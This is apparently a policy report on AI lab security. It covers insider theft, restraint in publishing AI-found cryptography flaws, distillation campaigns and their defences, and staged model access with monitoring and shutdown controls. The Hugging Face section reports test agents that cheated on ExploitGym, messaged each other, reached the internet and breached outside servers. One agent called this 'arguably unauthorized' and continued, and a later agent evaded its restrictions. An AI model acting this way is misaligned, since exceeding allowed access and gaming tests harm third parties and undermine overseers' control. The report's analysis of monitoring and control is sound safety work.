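In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign government and carries a longer maximum sentence. In August the judge threw out part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the theft convictions stood, but the judge found the evidence too weak to prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

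In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Ding was already appealing by then, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The stolen files mainly concerned Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, so they are a borderline fit for RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, but the case is still a useful test of the personnel measures. A check on Ding's last day would have come too late, because the files had left Google's network months earlier. Software that flagged large transfers to a personal account, which RAND recommends at ISL3, would have had almost a year to catch them.

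File monitoring would not help against a hidden recording device. In a more recent case, prosecutors have accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding one in an executive conference room. A court ordered the engineer to remain in custody after prosecutors cited "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, the device could have picked up plans before anyone put them in a document.

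AI companies have been hiring former intelligence workers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 24 November 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, employees outside the Superintelligence Lab could not enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit.

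In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more such applications. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they joined. The new staff and turnstiles suggest that companies take the threat seriously, but outsiders cannot tell from them which RAND level a company has reached.

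### Restraint in publishing

Even a developer that never leaks a secret can help attackers by publishing a dangerous discovery. Researchers usually publish so that others can check and extend their work, but security specialists who find a new flaw often first tell the people who can fix it and publish the details later. Restraint in publishing extends this custom to AI research, where each developer largely decides for itself what is too dangerous to share.

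In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers found using the company's Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time, so there was a good case for publishing both.

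In a comment that Willison (2026) posted, the cryptographer Matthew Green thought AI's new skill had come at an ideal time. The internet is moving from older encryption to post-quantum methods, which are meant to resist quantum computers. If researchers break a weak candidate now, they can replace it before everyone depends on it. Green thought this would not hold if AI defeated all the mathematical problems that post-quantum encryption relies on.

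### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish the details of another set of discoveries. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the US government. VandeHei, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), traces the private discussions back to the summer and says that Google was also involved, but less so. In VandeHei's account, the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

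On 2 December the government issued two public notices. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The notices conflict less than they seem to, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, and because the fuller wording that Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) shows that the NSA was describing the discoveries together with existing concerns about quantum computers.

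The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had gone further in private. According to Faisal's summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the NSA. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December, however, the NSA pushed back on the reports, according to Barrett in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). No request has been published, so outsiders cannot establish exactly what the agency asked for.

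The companies did not mention a pause in the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

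The AI companies cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), an essay by Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Goldwasser supports coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptographers trust a system after many people have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies want to continue their research, but neither interest makes the argument wrong.

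Whether a pause would help depends largely on how a rival is most likely to learn of a weakness. A pause in the United States would mainly delay defenders if the rival's own researchers would soon find the weakness, but it would help more if the rival would have to steal it, because every new result in a poorly protected company adds to what a thief can take. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared theft by China, and they had reason to, since outside estimates put both companies' security at or just below SL3. Moving the work to a small, well-guarded team would reduce that risk without stopping the research, though fewer people would be looking for weaknesses.

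### The case against secrecy

Secrecy can hold back the research that makes AI safer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, as an example of a valuable secret. The method also helps make models do what people want, and its publication allowed researchers everywhere to study its flaws. If a company kept all such methods secret, outside safety researchers could not use them, and strict internal limits on who can see them could shut out the company's own safety staff too.

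Some safety findings reveal little about how to build a stronger model. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research showed that a model could behave normally until a trigger appeared, and that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it in their warning about poisoned training data, so publishing it has already helped people who design defences. Publishing it may also have given attackers ideas, so safety research still needs review before publication.

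Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge a risk. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say which encryption methods were weak. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two older methods, was affected. Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Traders were guessing at what a few people already knew, and The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, then fell back the same day.

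Those people also gained power over everyone else. The Rupture Brief objects that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming private owners of knowledge about where the internet's encryption fails. Hinchcliffe, in *The New Crypto Wars* (2026), argues for faster defence and accountable institutions instead of a permanent monopoly over discovery. VandeHei compares the NSA's unpublicised scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, but considers the government's handling of the cryptography findings smart and proactive. British officials confirmed that they knew of the discovery too, so knowledge of it extended beyond two companies and one agency. Critics could reasonably ask for independent cryptographers to examine the findings in confidence and say publicly whether they agree with the official assessment.

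Security measures could also discriminate by nationality. None of the measures in RAND's summary tables excludes anyone because of their nationality, but travel restrictions and reports on personal relationships burden people with family abroad more than others. US security clearances are generally open only to citizens, so a company that relied on them would shut many foreign researchers out of its most important work. Those researchers could also leave for a competitor in another country and take what they know with them. The Ding ruling is another reason for care. The jury was right that Ding stole secrets, but the judge found that prosecutors had not proved he colluded with the Chinese government. Supporters of vetting can answer that a company should apply the same rules to everyone, investigate specific conduct and allow appeals. Equal rules would reduce open discrimination, but they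 would not remove the extra burden on people with foreign ties.

### Publishing the warning without the recipe

Publishing what people need to protect themselves, while withholding the instructions for an attack, can meet several of these objections. The joint statement of 5 December roughly follows this approach. Organisations learned that some current encryption has weaknesses, that the post-quantum standards are unaffected and that they should switch quickly. They can act on that advice without knowing how the attacks work. For AI safety more broadly, a developer could disclose a dangerous ability, the tests that revealed it and the safeguards it has added, while withholding the training method.

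It is not always clear how much a warning can reveal without helping someone exploit the weakness. A rival who learns that a weakness exists knows it is worth searching for, and naming the affected algorithm narrows the search. Withholding the name also hinders defenders, because they cannot tell which systems to replace first.

Secrecy also becomes less useful as other researchers catch up or organisations replace the vulnerable systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may give one for years. A developer could therefore set a date to review each decision to withhold a finding, and publish it once the danger has passed. Anthropic and OpenAI have given a date for moving their own systems to new encryption, but none for releasing their methods.

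## Copying a model through its public service

A developer that keeps its weights and methods secret still sends its model's answers to every customer. A competitor can open an account, ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the new one the student.

### Questions in, training data out

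Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

In the early form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher looks at a photograph and gives 90 per cent to "dog", 9 per cent to "wolf" and 1 per cent to "cat". Training adjusts the student to make this number as small as possible:

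mismatch = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃)

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. A student that guesses 60, 20 and 20 per cent scores about 0.62. One that matches the teacher exactly scores about 0.36, the lowest possible value. That student has also learned that this dog looks a little like a wolf, which the label "dog" alone would not have taught it.

Commercial chatbots mostly return text, so competitors have to use that text to copy them. The simplest method is for a competitor to collect questions and the chatbot's answers, then train its own model to produce similar answers. It can also have the chatbot grade its model's attempts, then use reinforcement learning to reward the attempts with high grades. Or it can ask the chatbot to invent thousands of practice tasks.

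Reasoning is especially valuable for training a student model because the steps in solving a hard maths problem show a method it can use on other problems, while the answer may be a single number.

### What the student gets

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model at once. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot do this because it works only as part of a larger training process. A competitor that uses distillation still needs chips, engineers and a model of its own, but it can shorten or skip some phases of development.

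Skills that show fully in written answers are the likely targets for copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists reasoning, coding and the use of software tools among the abilities that competitors tried to extract from Claude. Knowledge transfers less completely because the student model is trained only on answers to the questions someone asked. The answers also don't reveal the teacher model's design or training methods.

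Safeguards may not transfer either. A competitor that asks only coding questions collects no examples of the original model refusing to help with a weapon. Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep the original safeguards, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken safety training. The developer of a distilled model can add its own safeguards, though, so the model is not necessarily dangerous.

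Nobody outside the companies can say how much a given campaign improved a model. Just Security notes that the gain probably depends on the skill, the student model's design and how well the developer uses the data.

### The companies' own figures

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy that ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems detected the attempt in real time. It did not say who was responsible, but attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies "all over the world".

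OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives the same day. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported that OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers".

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

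Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. If accurate, this is detailed evidence, but Anthropic published its conclusions and not the logs, so outsiders cannot check it. Besides protecting its sales, Anthropic has a policy interest in the matter. It supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues that distillation explains much of the Chinese progress that others cite as proof that the limits have failed.

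In June, Anthropic told senators about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba. Reuters reported that the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Assuming each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 57.6 billion tokens, or about 0.6 per cent of a training collection of 10 trillion. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but plenty for refining one. At an assumed price of $15 per million, the tokens would cost about $864,000.

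### The advisory of September 2026

In an April memo, the White House had already accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns. The most detailed official accusation followed on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The three agencies allege that six companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The models the companies targeted included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

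| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3, from late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and "significant" Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve coding, customer service dialogue and image creation |
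| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 to improve the reasoning and coding of M2 |
| StepFun | – | Used Claude and GPT-5 models from late 2025 to early 2026 for the coding and agentic skills of Step 4 |
| Z.AI | – | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and also used Claude Opus, by mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies connected directly as well as through cloud providers and through resellers that hide the customer's identity. Some of these resellers belong to a grey market known as "transfer stations". Teams also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and when a developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

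Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with known release dates. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the list of models it supposedly used includes GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after the mid-2025 end date they give. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed fake accounts to learn from it. These problems do not undermine the whole case, but they are reasons to be careful with its details.

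A bigger disagreement is about how much distillation matters. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the extracted data. Toner, testifying five months earlier, accepted that the evidence of distillation was strong but thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She pointed to real innovation and other forms of theft. The agencies may know more from secret sources, but their published evidence shows how hard the companies tried without showing how much they gained.

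### The replies from China

The next day, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry disputed none of the specific allegations, and that no company was known to have disputed them by 10 September.

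Moonshot employee Randy Xia had, however, answered an earlier version of the charge. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had drawn on Fable to develop Kimi K3. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also said evidence was lacking.

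Xia's timeline is a good argument against the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the claim that Moonshot used some Fable data. MiniMax's quick switch shows how soon a developer can start collecting data, and a developer can then refine a nearly finished model in days.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

**Customer checks.** Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it has tightened verification for the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often exploited. Students and small companies therefore face more paperwork. The ban on sales in China also shuts out people who have no interest in training models, and some of them buy access from the same resellers that distillers use. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of other customers.

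**Usage limits.** The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic. A business that has just switched suppliers can show the same pattern. Limits on single accounts are also easy to avoid by using more accounts. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account. If every account stayed open for all 45 days, that is 26 a day, fewer than many office workers send.

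**Detecting coordinated accounts.** Developers can instead look for accounts that share payment methods, act at the same times or send variations of one prompt. This finds campaigns that a limit would miss, but even an accurate detector wrongly flags many customers when most are honest. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so about four in five flagged accounts are honest. Cutting the rate of wrongful flags to 0.1 per cent would reduce the number of honest accounts flagged to 9,975. Customers also have to accept closer inspection of their prompts.

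**Withholding reasoning.** Google usually shows users a summary of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full text. This leaves competitors with poorer training data, but it also withholds information from programmers tracing an error and researchers studying how the model works. Competitors can try to get the model to reveal its reasoning or reconstruct it afterwards. In October 2026 researchers reported a flaw in OpenAI's handling of reasoning that could make distilling a rival model cheaper (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

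The agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, and Google says it has defences that can make a student model perform worse. This may be the most troubling measure for honest users, because they may never find out that they are getting slightly worse code or medical information, whereas they would know if their account were closed and could appeal. The agencies say that distillers run quality checks to detect such tricks, so they are more likely to notice than innocent users. Anthropic wants countermeasures that leave legitimate customers unaffected, which depends on telling them apart from distillers.

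Developers can also restrict access to a model by topic. Lawfare reports that Claude Fable 5 passed questions about model distillation to a less capable model, including those from people with an ordinary academic interest in the subject.

**Sharing information among rivals.** A copying campaign spread across several companies' services may look harmless to each company. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers, but Toner heard that company lawyers advise limiting this sharing for fear of antitrust liability. If companies shared a list of suspects, one company's mistake could get a customer banned from every service, so customers would need a way to correct errors.

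Just Security calls these private defences triage, since distillers replace banned accounts within hours and face almost no penalty. The timing of the largest campaign Anthropic has reported supports that view, as it began in April, after the company announced stronger defences in February. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but the publicity evidently did not deter every distiller.

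### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Google describes unauthorised distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls that "a somewhat loaded position". The owner keeps the model, and the competitor receives answers the service was built to sell.

Breach of contract is easier to establish. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic concluded that the campaigns broke their terms of service. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and suing a company in China over accounts opened in false names is unlikely to succeed.

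Trade secret law is less certain to apply. Toner thinks it might apply if distillation let a competitor recreate a developer's training data by improper means. Just Security says it is an open question whether extracted answers count as trade secrets, since the developer gives those answers to customers. It says the US law against unauthorised computer access fits better, because the distillers used fraudulent credentials. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that export controls did not cover distillation in June 2026.

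People who see distillation as ordinary competition can point out that companies have always studied one another's products. Developers also routinely distil their own models, as Google did to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models. Few people object when academics distil commercial models, as long as they are not building a competitor.

The way the American companies trained their own models further weakens their complaint. They used text gathered from the internet, in some cases perhaps against the wishes and terms of the sites that published it, and copyright owners are suing them. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's disclosure by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fake accounts, that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the US government has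 a separate interest in keeping these abilities from China's military.

The point about fake accounts is persuasive, but it is an objection to the deception and leaves open whether learning from another model's answers is wrong in itself. The military argument gives the US government a reason to act against Chinese companies, but it doesn't explain why a French or South Korean developer should refrain from copying.

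### A rule that could bind every developer

A ban on all distillation would prohibit Gemini Flash and much university research. Requiring everyone to obey every developer's terms of service would let the leading companies set rules for their competitors, including bans on building a competing product.

A rule against deceptive access would be narrower and easier to defend. Developers would agree not to use false identities, resellers that conceal the customer, or new accounts opened to get around a ban. An American company that did this to a Chinese one would break the same rule. A competitor that bought access openly could still face a contract claim, but nobody would need to accuse it of theft. The rule would also cover the companies outside China that Google says it has caught.

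The developer of a student model should have a separate safety duty, because the model can be dangerous even if the developer paid for every answer used to train it. The developer should test the model for harmful abilities and add safeguards, without assuming that it learned the teacher's safeguards along with its skills.

Compliance with either rule would be hard to check from the finished model. An auditor would need records of where the training data came from, and Chinese developers have little reason to share those records while American companies are in court over their own training data.

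## Opening access in stages, from the laboratory to the public

Staged access is meant to limit dangers that begin when only the developer's own researchers can use a model, as well as distillation by competitors, which becomes possible only once outsiders can use it. The practice dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and false news. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

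A model that goes all the way passes through six stages.

| Stage | Who gets in | What the developer should check first | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | The people who train and test the model, in sealed computing environments | That the environment holds and monitors are running | Yes, if the model stayed inside |
| Wider staff | Employees who use the model in their daily work | The model's behaviour in tests; filters against misuse | Partly: staff lose access, but changes to code and data remain |
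| Government testers | Officials and their technical experts | That the testers can keep the model secure | Partly: access ends, but officials keep what they learned |
| Selected partners | Companies and researchers the developer has vetted | Each partner's identity, purpose and security | Partly: partners keep their findings |
| Public service | Anyone who opens an account | Full safety tests, with outside testers for the strongest models | Partly: the developer can withdraw the model, but not its past answers |
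| Downloadable weights | Anyone at all | Everything above, and what people could turn the model into | No |

Developers can skip stages, and some research models never leave the first one.

One reason to open access gradually is that the developer can find a rare fault while there are only one or two cases to clean up. To take invented numbers, suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. A safety test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If 3,000 employees then give the model 20 tasks a day each, the chance of seeing it on the first day is about 45 per cent. A public service that handles 100 million tasks a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily. This example assumes that employees use the model as customers would, which is reasonable for accidents but not for misuse, because few employees try to use the model to build weapons.

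OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which the company first opened to a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that the tests before internal use had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole tasks instead of single steps and then restored limited access. The company sees this as support for gradual release. The case is also evidence that a model can pass the checks for a stage without being ready for it.

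### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The White House commitments of 2023 had focused on public releases, and models still in the laboratory had seemed fairly harmless by comparison.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym to measure how well agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task by themselves, could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents should have worked separately and without the internet. Instead they exchanged messages through a shared internal service, got online and searched other organisations' computers for the answers. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained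 some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because the published version of the test also checked the method. OpenAI's version did not, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and continued anyway, while others refused to take part.

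OpenAI had warnings as early as late May, when one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service. Security staff, unaware of what the messages meant, repaired it and let the tests resume. An alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

OpenAI believes that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim calls for some caution, because the company used lessons from this incident to improve its monitors, and a detector usually does well on the case its makers studied. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, criticized the monitoring in place at the time. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), he describes close attention to agents' logs as "101 of agent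 monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had monitored only the "highest risk workloads", which evidently did not include a test of hacking skills.

A more important finding for staged access is that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The agents in the original test ran without many of ChatGPT's protections, so the version inside the laboratory was far more dangerous than the one a customer would have used. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated the models' behaviour and published their work separately, so the public does not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

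By early August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had breached other organisations' systems during safety tests (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). In Meta's case, an outside testing firm had misconfigured the environment but stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

### Two pauses

After the attack, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that Astra, then in development, might reach the company's highest category of cyber risk.

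The company extended its monitoring at the same time. Simple detectors now check all output from the models concerned and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That is a lot of computing power for a company short of chips, and a competitor that skips monitoring can train faster.

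The new system had its first serious test a month later, on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job, according to Stan (2026). If the alert was in the most serious class, OpenAI's staff far exceeded their own 30-minute limit.

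OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It found the cause and added two independent barriers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This escape did far less damage than the one in July, yet it led to a broader stop. By halting its most valuable work over a question to a chatbot, OpenAI accepted that small breaches deserve a response before a large one occurs. But it could end the pause whenever it liked, without any outsider agreeing that the repairs were good enough.

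### The rules OpenAI adopted

In October OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers and that they found several weaknesses. This testing continues. Models that customers will use online must therefore learn to do so without practising on the real internet, which may leave them less prepared.

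OpenAI also built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop the output of any research job that runs a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops if the system breaks down. Researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program they write. The remaining delay comes from the way the computers store permissions, and engineers are trying to reduce it to zero.

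The 35 seconds begin only once someone has decided to stop the job. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed after a person had started looking, so a faster switch would have saved little time unless the decision had also come sooner. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut jobs down automatically, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company already does this when a monitor detects a model reaching the internet from a training environment. With automatic shutdown, however, every false alarm stops an expensive run.

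OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves from internal use to release. Reviewers examine the model together with the safeguards for the next stage, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company's leaders to reject the group's recommendations. The reviewers work for the company that wants to sell the model, which is the usual argument for external auditors.

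The 2025 framework had already set two thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The company had thus recognised the danger of unreleased models in writing more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, but its monitors did not cover the test in which the attack took place. OpenAI wants safety documentation before training continues, but it calls a fully rigorous version "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that engineers could not have predicted.

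OpenAI argues for stricter controls on research use than the small number of users would suggest. A model in training has not finished its safety training, and it may take a huge number of actions without a person checking each one. Researchers also build larger teams of agents than customers normally do, including a team of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

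### Use by the wider staff

Internal use begins when employees start using the model outside the sealed environment. At OpenAI, the model may then have access to the internet and the company's chat channels, source code and product development systems. The company calls this a major change in risk. Isolating the model no longer helps much, since employees want it to read their files and change their programs.

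OpenAI therefore tests whether the model tries to evade security restrictions, and replays past jobs from Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model would have handled them. It installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. Employees who use Codex must normally run a second system that examines risky actions and returns them to the user for a decision. OpenAI also monitors all use of frontier models at this stage, especially for attempts to send its data outside the company.

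A developer can cut off its staff's access to a model within minutes, but it may need weeks to find everything the model changed. It also has to check any code the model wrote for the software that runs its own monitors. Returning to an earlier stage of access is much easier if the developer keeps records of the model's changes and gives it only the access each job requires.

A developer may also keep a model at this stage for months while it prepares a public launch or decides against one. Rules that take effect at release do not apply during this time. Nolan points out that many governance proposals have had this gap. OpenAI's rules do cover the period, but the company set them itself, and a rival may have looser rules or none.

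### What government testers can do

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could test a model and suggest improvements but had no power to stop a launch. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

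The center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its independence has come into question. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported in November that a White House office had asked officials at the center to report to it informally. Testers are useful to the public partly because they can report bad results. A White House that wants American companies to move quickly, or is quarrelling with one of them, might prefer a different result from the one the testers found.

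Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a larger role for the security agencies. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

1. The government develops classified benchmarks, which are secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and sets a threshold.
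2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is above the threshold. If it is, the model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get access, not directly before the public launch, which may be much later. Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The benchmarks also measure only cyber capability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify under the order.

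Section 3 of the order also bars anyone from reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* describes this as forbidding agencies to impose licences, but the wording is narrower. Agencies cannot use this section to create a licence, but the order does not prevent Congress from passing a law that requires one.

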